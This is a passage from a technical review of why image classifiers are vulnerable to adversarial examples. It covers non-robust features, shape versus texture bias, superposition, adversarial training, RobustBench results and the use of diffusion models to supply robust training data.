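| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the standard classifier | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images gave the new network some robustness, though far less than adversarial training did. Later tests found even less against L∞ attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, and measured robust accuracy of 18.93% at an L2 budget of 0.5 and 12.37% at an L∞ budget of 4/255. The L2 result was close to the original figure. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) measured 2.0% at an L∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

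To find the reason, Crawford and colleagues used the network trained on the rebuilt images to build a second set by the same method. These new images mostly looked like their starting images, as they do when a standard classifier guides the process. The network therefore apparently relied on non-robust features, even though its training images came from a robust classifier. The data affect robustness, but filtering the images once does not prevent a network from learning fragile patterns in them during ordinary training.

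### Training on attacked images with the attacker's labels

The second experiment tested whether non-robust features alone are enough to classify images. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a standard network assigned it a chosen target class, using 100 steps of projected gradient descent and an L2 budget of 0.5. They then relabelled each image with its target class to build a new training set. For example, a picture of a bird that the network now classified as a cat was labelled "cat", although a person would still see a bird and consider the label wrong.

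They made one version of the set with random targets and another in which each image's target was the next class in a fixed order, so all birds were labelled "cat" and all deer "dog". They trained a new network on each set and tested it on clean images with their correct labels. They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts photographs into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects.

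| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, next class in order | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Restricted ImageNet. The fixed-order result is stronger evidence because visible shape indicated the wrong label throughout training. A network that had learned from the birds' shapes would have labelled clean birds "cat". On CIFAR-10, the new network gave the correct label to 43.7% of clean test images and the shifted label to only 16.2%.

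A control confirmed that the perturbations carried the information. When the perturbations came from a robust classifier, the new network gave the correct label to 5.8% of clean images and the shifted label to 65.5%, because it had learned to match the visible objects with the wrong labels.

This result is hard to reconcile with Tanay and Griffin's suggestion that adversarial examples come only from overfitting. If a perturbation exploited only an accident in one network's weights, a second network trained on it would learn nothing about clean images. The result may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-order set, and the designs that learned the most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original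 network.

The effect also appears in medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target version of the experiment on five medical collections with an L∞ budget of 4/255. The new networks reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%.

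### Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on these experiments. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but independently reproduced the relabelling result.

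Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the perturbations contain faint traces of robust features. With random targets, a network could learn from even a weak trace of a visible feature, since nothing else visible predicts the label. A linear classifier restricted to ten provably robust features scored 23.5% on clean images after training on the random-target set, so robust features account for some of the accuracy obtained with that set. The same classifier scored 6.81%, below chance, after training on the fixed-order set, and Goh concluded that non-robust features probably explain most of the accuracy there.

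Another comment, by Eric Wallace, showed that a network can also learn from an earlier network's ordinary mistakes. Training on the relabelled set might therefore be just another way to copy one network's knowledge into a second. In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted the comparison but argued that it supports their account, because the second network can do well on clean images only if the copied features are useful there.

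The most direct challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built perturbations that exploit one network while avoiding features that others share. Nakkiran trained a target network f and ten further networks f₁ to f₁₀ of the same design from different random starting weights, then searched for a perturbation that minimised

L(f, x, t) + averageᵢ L(fᵢ, x, y)

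The first term pushes the target network towards the wrong class t, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the correct class y. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded on the target network 98.6% of the time. A newly trained network gave the same wrong answer 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for perturbations from the standard attack.

Nakkiran then ran the fixed-order experiment with these perturbations. The new network gave the shifted label to 75.9% of clean images and classified only 2.5% correctly, compared with 23.7% when the perturbations came from the standard attack. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit what Nakkiran called bugs, which are faults in a particular network that correspond to nothing useful in the data.

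Nakkiran used a toy problem to show how such faults can arise. The images were either almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of them had the wrong label. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a deep network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 images, including the mislabelled ones, changes of 0.01 per pixel were enough to alter its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data. The problem contains no fragile pattern that predicts the label, so the weakness came from fitting the mislabelled images.

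Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples rely on useful features, so fixing the bugs would solve only part of the problem. They also noted that Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer and that a new network learned nothing from them, which fits their explanation of transfer.

Crawford and colleagues later estimated how common each kind is. They measured how far a perturbation moved the average prediction of four other networks trained from different random starts, and compared this with the usual difference between clean images of the two classes. At a budget of 3/255, 39.6% of successful attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network moved the average by less than a tenth of that difference, so they were mostly specific to the network under attack. At 8/255, the usual budget, only 0.2% did, so standard attacks of that size rely almost entirely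 on patterns that other networks share. Crawford and colleagues treat shared patterns as features of the data, but these patterns could also come from the networks' common design. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead examines a possible cause inside the network, the overlap between features that share neurons.

Network-specific adversarial examples and those that manipulate shared features also respond differently to changes in training. Crawford and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours solutions whose loss stays low when the network's weights change slightly. Network-specific examples became much rarer, but the average L2 perturbation needed to manipulate shared features stayed at 0.38. Adversarial training raised that average to 1.61.

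### Whether the features are useful without labels

Li and colleagues questioned whether a pattern counts as useful if it helps only networks trained on labels. They rebuilt images from a standard classifier, as in the control condition above, and trained networks on them by three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning matches altered copies of the same image, masked-image modelling fills in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on the features each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with natural images.

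On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio for any method was 0.307 with the non-robust images and 0.791 with images rebuilt from a robust classifier. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when they had the same design. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

This narrows the original claim without refuting it. A method that has to fill in a missing patch gains little from a faint pattern when visible edges and colours account for most of the pixels. The same pattern can be useful to a network trained only to predict labels, which is the setting Ilyas and colleagues described. The finding is relevant to remedies because it suggests that learning to reproduce images favours different features from learning to classify them.

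### Texture, shape and fine detail

People and networks also differ in how they use cues that people can see. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. They showed these pictures to people and to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual score:

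shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 42.9% for AlexNet. The ImageNet task requires little information about overall shape. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still placed the correct label among its top five for 70.0% of photographs. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, ResNet-50's shape bias rose to 81%.

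Later work disputes the claim that these networks favour texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) noted that the mixed pictures had texture across the background as well as the object, and that some textures included pieces of outline. People had also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time. When they smoothed away texture, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut each image into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. These results suggest that the network depended most on small pieces of shape.

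Newer networks come closer to people on the shuffled images. ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy when trained with a modern recipe, and ConvNeXtV2, a more recent convolutional network, kept 65%. Of the models Burgert and colleagues tested, those trained on both images and text matched people best. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) likewise found that adding language to training makes networks rely less on texture and more on shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models rely more on shape than traditional convolutional networks do.

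These studies show that training on labels can lead classifiers to use a different mix of cues than people do. They do not identify the patterns behind imperceptible attacks, because people can see textures such as elephant skin. Patterns at high spatial frequencies, where brightness changes over only a few pixels, are better candidates. In the *Distill* exchange, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer described networks that classify images from their high-frequency content alone, even though it looks meaningless to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may lack the visual acuity to see such patterns, or may be unable to combine fine details spread across a whole image.

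Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, tested how fine detail affects a standard and a robust ResNet-50 on 50,000 clean ImageNet photographs. Only the standard network classified 5,002 of them correctly, and strong blurring, which removes high frequencies, cut its accuracy on these from 100% to 23.7%. Only the robust network classified another 2,140 correctly, and milder blurring raised the standard network's accuracy on those from zero to 31.8%. Fine detail therefore helps the standard network classify some photographs and misleads it on others.

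Part of the second result follows from how they chose the images. The standard network was wrong on every image in that group, so any alteration could only raise its score. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from the group, but about as many others joined it. Many of these photographs may simply lie close to a class boundary.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

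If non-robust features help classify clean images, giving them up may reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues based their framework partly on *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, a 2018 paper in which Tsipras and colleagues argued that this trade-off exists. A small model with one robust feature and many non-robust ones shows how the trade-off can arise.

Suppose each image has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One robust feature equals y in 95% of images and −y in the rest. Another 10,000 weak features are each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.03y and variance 1. A single weak feature has the same sign as y only 51.2% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy should therefore rely on the weak features.

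An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y. Their average is then correct only 0.13% of the time. This attack cannot change the robust feature's sign, so a classifier that uses that feature alone scores 95% with or without the attack.

No cleverer combination of the features escapes the conflict. After the attack, an image whose robust feature is correct has exactly the same statistics as a clean image of the other class whose robust feature is wrong. Such conflicting images make up 5% of the clean data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong, so it can classify at most a fifth of their attacked counterparts correctly. This limits its robust accuracy to 19%. In general, if the robust feature is correct with probability p of at least one half, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has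 robust accuracy of at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

Accuracy and robustness conflict only if the robust feature is sometimes wrong. If it always matched the label, a classifier could ignore the weak features without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues give such an example, where a perfectly accurate and robust boundary exists, yet ordinary training finds one that is accurate but fragile.

Photographs may be closer to this second case, since people name most of them correctly without using patterns that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Robust networks do lose accuracy in practice, by 2 to 12 percentage points in Mouton and colleagues' medical tests. But we can't tell from such a loss whether the robust cues in the images are insufficient or the network has failed to learn them.

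## Interference between features that share neurons

Ilyas and colleagues traced adversarial examples to fragile patterns in the images. Another account traces them to how a network represents image features. A layer may have to represent more features than it has neurons, so the features share neurons and interfere with one another. Researchers call this sharing superposition, and an attacker may be able to exploit the interference.

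### Why features have to overlap

When an image passes through a layer of n neurons, the layer's activity is a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space. In this account, a feature is a property of the image, such as fur or a wheel, that the network represents as a direction in that space. The activity h is a sum of these directions:

h = Σ aᵢvᵢ

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i in the image, and vᵢ is its direction, scaled to length 1. The next layer can read off feature j by taking the dot product of h with vⱼ. Since vⱼ · vⱼ = 1, this gives

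vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ_(i≠j) aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The first term is the feature's own strength. The rest is interference, the sum of the other features' strengths weighted by how much their directions overlap with vⱼ. Interference is zero if all the directions are perpendicular, but an n-dimensional space has only n perpendicular directions. If a layer represents more than n features, some of their directions must overlap.

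In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed why training can favour this arrangement. They trained a small network to compress five features into two neurons and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon.

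When five features are arranged as a regular pentagon, a feature with strength 1 produces false readings of 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81 for the other four. The network can remove these by subtracting a small constant from each reading and setting negative results to zero. Serious errors occur mainly when several features are present at once, which seldom happens if each one is rare.

### How small activations add up

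Suppose a layer represents 100 features with 20 neurons. If the directions are spread evenly, the squares of one feature's overlaps with the other 99 add up to 100/20 − 1 = 4, so a typical overlap is √(4/99), or about 0.2. For simplicity, let every overlap be 0.2 or −0.2. The next layer detects a dog's snout only if the reading for that feature exceeds 0.5. In an ordinary picture without a snout, two other features might be present at strength 1. Together they add at most 0.4 to the snout reading, so the network correctly detects no snout.

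An attacker now starts from a blank picture and changes each of the other 99 features by 0.03, up or down to match the sign of its overlap. The interference is 99 × 0.03 × 0.2 ≈ 0.59, so the network detects a snout even though the snout feature's own strength is still zero. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically produce a reading of about 0.06. The attacker's change has a Euclidean length of 0.30, half the length needed to get the same reading by activating the snout feature directly.

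The sum works like the one in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, with overlaps in place of weights. A false detection can also feed into the next layer and help the attacker exploit the overlaps there.

### Toy networks with known features

Elhage and colleagues measured this effect in toy networks that rebuild their input x as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The weights that rebuild the first feature are (1, 0, 0, 0, …) without superposition and more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …) with it, where ε is a small overlap. An attacker can use each of the extra nonzero entries. As superposition formed, perturbations a tenth as long as the average input became more than three times as damaging.

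Under the interference explanation, vulnerability to adversarial examples could persist even with unlimited training data, because superposition, in which features share neurons, is the best solution when features are sparse. This distinguishes it from explanations based on overfitting.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained 30 networks to represent 100 features with 20 neurons. Each feature was present in 10% to 100% of the training examples. Rarer features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability, except for a dip when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. They don't explain the dip, but it may occur because each feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other, which gives an attacker few sources of interference to combine.

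They also trained networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. For a given rarity of features, these networks represented fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. They were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted, so the arrangement of the feature directions seems to matter as well as their number. Elhage and colleagues had briefly tried adversarial training too and found that it reduced superposition, but eliminating it took perturbations 80% as long as the input vector.

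In both studies, "vulnerability" means how much a perturbation worsens the network's reconstruction of its input. These networks don't label their inputs, so the experiments show that overlaps between features amplify small changes, but not that the overlaps cause misclassification.

### Indirect evidence from ResNet18

Nobody knows the true features of a full-size network, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a few directions at a time, chosen from a large learned set. Gorton and Lewis applied this method to versions of the ImageNet classifier ResNet18 that were adversarially trained at different strengths. With the same number of directions, the autoencoders rebuilt the more robust networks' activity more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition, since a smaller set of features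 should be easier to separate.

Attacked images also activated more of the learned features. In the network's last stage, the average number of active features rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under projected gradient descent, but only to 128 under the weaker one-step attack. This fits the idea that strong attacks work by disturbing many features at once.

Neither result measures overlap directly. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that other possible explanations for the better reconstruction remain untested. For example, adversarial training might make a layer's activity vary in fewer directions, much as robust networks have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds. That would make the activity easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlapped. Gorton and Lewis also couldn't vary the amount of superposition in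 ResNet18 to see whether robustness changed too, as they had done in the toy networks.

### A classifier whose true labels can be computed

Stevinson and colleagues built a toy task with labels. Each input lists amounts of evidence for k classes, and the true label is the class with the most total evidence. They can therefore check exactly whether a perturbation has changed the true label, which is impossible with photographs. The network compresses the input x into m dimensions, h = Wₑx, and gives each class c the score w_c · h.

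To change the label from s to t, an attacker has to raise the target's score relative to the source's. A perturbation δ changes this difference by

(w_t − w_s) · Wₑδ = δ · Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)

For vectors of fixed length, the dot product is largest when they are parallel, so the best perturbation of a given length points along Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s). In the trained networks, the evidence for each class i entered along nearly the same direction wᵢ that the network used to read it out. The best perturbation therefore changes the evidence for class i in proportion to wᵢ · (w_t − w_s), even if i is neither the source nor the target class.

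For example, let w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1) in an attack from class 1 to class 2. If w₃ = (0.71, 0.71), the product for class 3 is zero and the attack does not change the evidence for that class. If w₃ = (0.71, −0.71), the product is −1.41, and the attack changes the evidence for class 3 more than for class 1 or class 2.

Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with the perturbations that projected gradient descent found. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for random ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Close agreement is expected because the network is linear, so the gradient of the difference between two scores is exactly the predicted direction, whether or not the classes overlap. Shi and colleagues likewise note that the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the weakness.

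Changing the amount of overlap was a better test. With as many dimensions as classes, the directions became perpendicular, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Robust accuracy fell steadily as more classes shared each dimension:

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Robust accuracy, 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

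The number of classes alone cannot explain this decline, because the network was far more robust with 10 classes in 5 dimensions (87.2%) than with 6 classes in 2 dimensions (31.0%).

The same task suggests why attacks transfer between networks. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, they overlap in the same way, so the same attacks work best on both. The training data affected how similar the arrangements became. When evidence for each class appeared independently, networks with different random starting weights arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate was 33% when classes tended to appear in fixed pairs, and 98% when the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to appear together, which pushed all the networks towards nearly the same arrangement.

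### Narrowing the last layer of image classifiers

To test the idea on images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they calculated how much the perturbation changed each class's score and how much that class's direction overlapped with w_t − w_s. They then correlated the two, leaving out the source and target classes because the attack's goal largely determines their values. In one attack that changed "truck" to "car", the perturbation also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score.

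The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 2/255. The last column covers ordinary damage such as blur, noise and simulated weather.

| Bottleneck dimensions | Correlation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

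ResNet-50 showed the same trend, with the correlation falling from 0.80 to 0.33 as the bottleneck widened. The trend also appeared in transformers without a bottleneck. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the effective number of dimensions in the final representation from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy on damaged images changes with clean accuracy, while accuracy under attack hardly changes. They conclude that the weakness is not just a general loss of capacity. But the same figures are evidence against overlap in the last layer being the main cause. Widening the bottleneck from 2 to 10 dimensions reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, yet accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points. Among images that the network classified correctly before the attack,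 the share still classified correctly under attack fell from about 20% to 15%. The overlaps predict which other classes an attack disturbs much better than they predict whether it succeeds.

Overlaps in earlier layers could still be responsible. In a preliminary study of a larger transformer from the CLIP family, Stevinson and colleagues replaced the activity of one layer at a time with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The model still misclassified 89% to 99% of the attacked images, so the autoencoder's learned features preserved most of what had misled it. The researchers did not measure whether overlaps between those features caused the errors.

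### Adversarial training can also add features

If superposition causes the weakness, one might expect adversarial training to reduce it in every network. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this prediction with an estimate of how many features a layer effectively uses. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer, calculated each learned feature's share pᵢ of the total activity, and combined the shares:

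F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

F is 10 when ten features have equal shares of the activity, and close to 1 when a single feature accounts for nearly all of it. Bereska and colleagues consider a layer to be in superposition when F exceeds the number of neurons in the layer.

The prediction failed. Adversarial training raised F by up to 100% on two-class tasks but lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features and the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while one short of capacity has to drop some.

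These results show that robust networks don't always have less superposition, but superposition could still play a more limited role in making networks vulnerable. F measures how many features a layer uses and how evenly it uses them, not how much their directions overlap. A robust network could therefore have more features and still arrange them so that fewer interfere with any one reading. The results are also compatible with Gorton and Lewis's findings for a similar network, because that network may run short of capacity on ImageNet's 1,000 classes but not on CIFAR-10. Both studies depend on sparse autoencoders, whose estimates change with their settings.

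In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found no fundamental change in a transformer's sparse features after further training on corrupted images. They used low- and high-frequency corruptions rather than the worst-case perturbations an attacker would choose.

### A sufficient cause or the primary one

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples. In their view, an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, and superposition may matter most in networks that are short of capacity. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the primary cause. They argue that it could explain why perturbations look like noise, since an attack disturbs many unrelated features. It could also explain why robust networks lose accuracy, since these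 networks have to give up some features. Finally, it could explain the results of Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment if the perturbations contain traces of features useful for classifying clean images.

This breadth is only modest support, because non-robust features can explain several of the same observations. Superposition also cannot be the cause in every case, because Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for linear classifiers of handwritten digits. These classifiers have no hidden layer in which to compress features, and they take in far more pixels than they have classes to distinguish. Shi and colleagues consider it unresolved whether the mechanism is necessary or even common in deep networks generally.

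## Training on attacks, and how a defence is tested

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images with their correct labels, works even though researchers have not agreed on which of these causes matters most. Any generative defence has to do at least as well.

### Learning against the worst perturbation

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as one formula:

min_θ E[ max_(‖δ‖ ≤ ε) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

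Here θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over labelled images. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep this worst loss low on average. If this average worst loss were close to zero, hardly any perturbation within the budget could fool the network, whatever method the attacker used.

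In each training step, the computer runs projected gradient descent on a small batch of images to attack the current network. It then holds the perturbed images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. The computer attacks each image afresh the next time it comes up, because the new weights have different weak points. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies holding the images fixed. Under the theorem, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst perturbation. This requires a smooth network and the exact worst perturbation. Neither condition is met here, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

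A linear classifier shows how adversarial training changes the weights. Suppose the score is Σ wᵢxᵢ, and the value xᵢ averages +dᵢ in one class and −dᵢ in the other. A positive weight wᵢ then adds wᵢdᵢ to the average margin, the amount by which the score favours the correct class. An attacker with a budget of ε can reduce this contribution by wᵢε, leaving wᵢ(dᵢ − ε). In the earlier example, the visible feature is ±1, the faint one is ±0.001 and the budget is 0.002. Each unit of weight on the visible feature therefore adds 0.998 to the worst-case margin, while each unit on the faint one subtracts 0.001. Ordinary training can use both features because both raise the average margin, but adversarial training pushes the faint feature's weight to zero.

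The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step attacks at larger budgets, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of images those attacks produce but had no resistance to projected gradient descent, a stronger attack. The network also has to be large, because a boundary that keeps every permitted version of an image on the correct side has to be more complicated than one that only separates the images themselves. Small networks trained against projected gradient descent gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task well from clean images.

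Training on attacks also protects a classifier only against roughly the perturbations used in training. A digit classifier trained on perturbations with an L∞ size of up to 0.3 lost accuracy sharply when attacks went slightly above that limit.

Every attack step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that, with the usual ten attack steps, each training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

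### The scores to beat

RobustBench, a public ranking by Croce and colleagues, tests models with AutoAttack and also records any lower accuracy found with another attack. The table shows the leading models for L∞ perturbations. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. Swin-L is a large vision transformer. The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares robust and ordinary classifiers.

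| Images | Budget | Leading model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, by Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16, with 50 million synthetic images | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% |

On CIFAR-10, a version of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network scores 44.04%, so the record rose by about 30 percentage points in seven years. It has not risen since. In 2026 Bunzel found no model on RobustBench from later than 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed Bartoldson and colleagues' network first on CIFAR-10.

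The CIFAR-10 page lists a higher AutoAttack figure, 75.28%, for MeanSparse, which adds an operator to Bartoldson and colleagues' trained network. The operator suppresses small deviations of each internal feature from its average, so small perturbations have less effect on later layers. But where the operator's output is constant, its gradient is zero, so a gradient-based attack can't use it there to work out how to change the image.

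Attackers can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation, which runs the real operator when computing the network's output but replaces it with a smoother function when computing the gradient. Under this attack, MeanSparse's robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the operator. On another CIFAR-10 network, the operator appeared to raise robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the attack reduced it to 68.94%. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists a drop from 44.78% to 42.25%, again just below the original network.

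The ImageNet leader also uses MeanSparse, and its 62.12% is an AutoAttack figure, so it may be too high for the same reason.

### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Papers on robust classifiers usually report clean accuracy but not what an ordinary classifier would have scored. Bunzel supplied this comparison for 186 models on RobustBench. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

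| Images and budget | Compared with the same or a similar design | Same design only | Best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 3.50 | 4.04 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 7.59 | 7.92 | 12.01 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 8.52 | 8.52 | 17.88 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 17.47 | 13.96 | 29.47 |

The last column overstates how much accuracy classifiers lose through adversarial training, because the best ordinary classifiers often have newer designs, and some learned from far more data. Comparing networks of the same design is fairer, but Bunzel could do this for only 90 of the models.

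Newer robust models lose less accuracy on clean images. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65%, 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier. Bartoldson and colleagues' network beats the 2017 network on both measures, with 93.68% clean accuracy against 87.14%. At least part of the early loss therefore came from how researchers trained the networks rather than from an unavoidable conflict in the images. The gap is larger on CIFAR-100, where the ten most robust models still trail the best ordinary classifier by 21 points.

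A defence can also give up some robustness to regain accuracy. One system on RobustBench blends the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one. It scores 95.23% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 68.06% under attack.

### How far more computing power could go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would close the remaining gap. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss with a formula of the kind used to plan the training of language models:

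L(N, D) = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E does not. B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares statistics of generated and real images and is zero when those statistics match.

Even with unlimited images of perfect quality, the fitted curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors, whereas their record network took just over 10²¹ operations.

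The forecast deserves caution because it extends nine orders of magnitude beyond its data, and especially because it covers only one collection of small images and one family of networks. A better training method would also follow a different curve. The 90% figure has some independent support, since a small test with people found that attacks on the record-holding network sometimes change what the picture appears to show.

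The formula was more directly useful for planning, because it implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the computing power used to train it. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same total computing power, scored 71.59%, compared with the older network's 70.69%.

### Diffusion models as a source of training images

Adversarial training needs a lot of data. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) explains that a network's robust accuracy on new images can start to fall while its loss on the training images is still improving. Extra images reduce this problem. Diffusion models can supply them because they have learned to remove noise, which lets them turn pure noise into a new picture of a requested class.

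RobustBench lists several versions of one network design, WideResNet-70-16, which show how much the extra images matter on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training images beyond CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million synthetic | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| Additional real data | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The training recipes differ in other ways, so the images may not account for all of the improvement. But Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a network on synthetic images alone, and it reached 71.7% robust and 93.27% clean accuracy, better than the 70.69% and 93.25% in the last row.

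In the standard recipe, the diffusion model learns only from the original training set, and its synthetic pictures are estimates of what other pictures of each class would look like. The best discriminative classifiers therefore already benefit from a generative model. A defence that uses such a model when classifying an image has to add to that benefit.

Huang and colleagues use the diffusion model's internal activity as well as its pictures. During training, they add a little noise to a clean image, pass it through a frozen diffusion model and record the activity of a middle layer. The classifier meanwhile receives the attacked version of the same image. A small extra network translates the classifier's activity into the diffusion model's format, and an added loss rewards similarity between the two:

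total loss = adversarial training loss − λ · similarity

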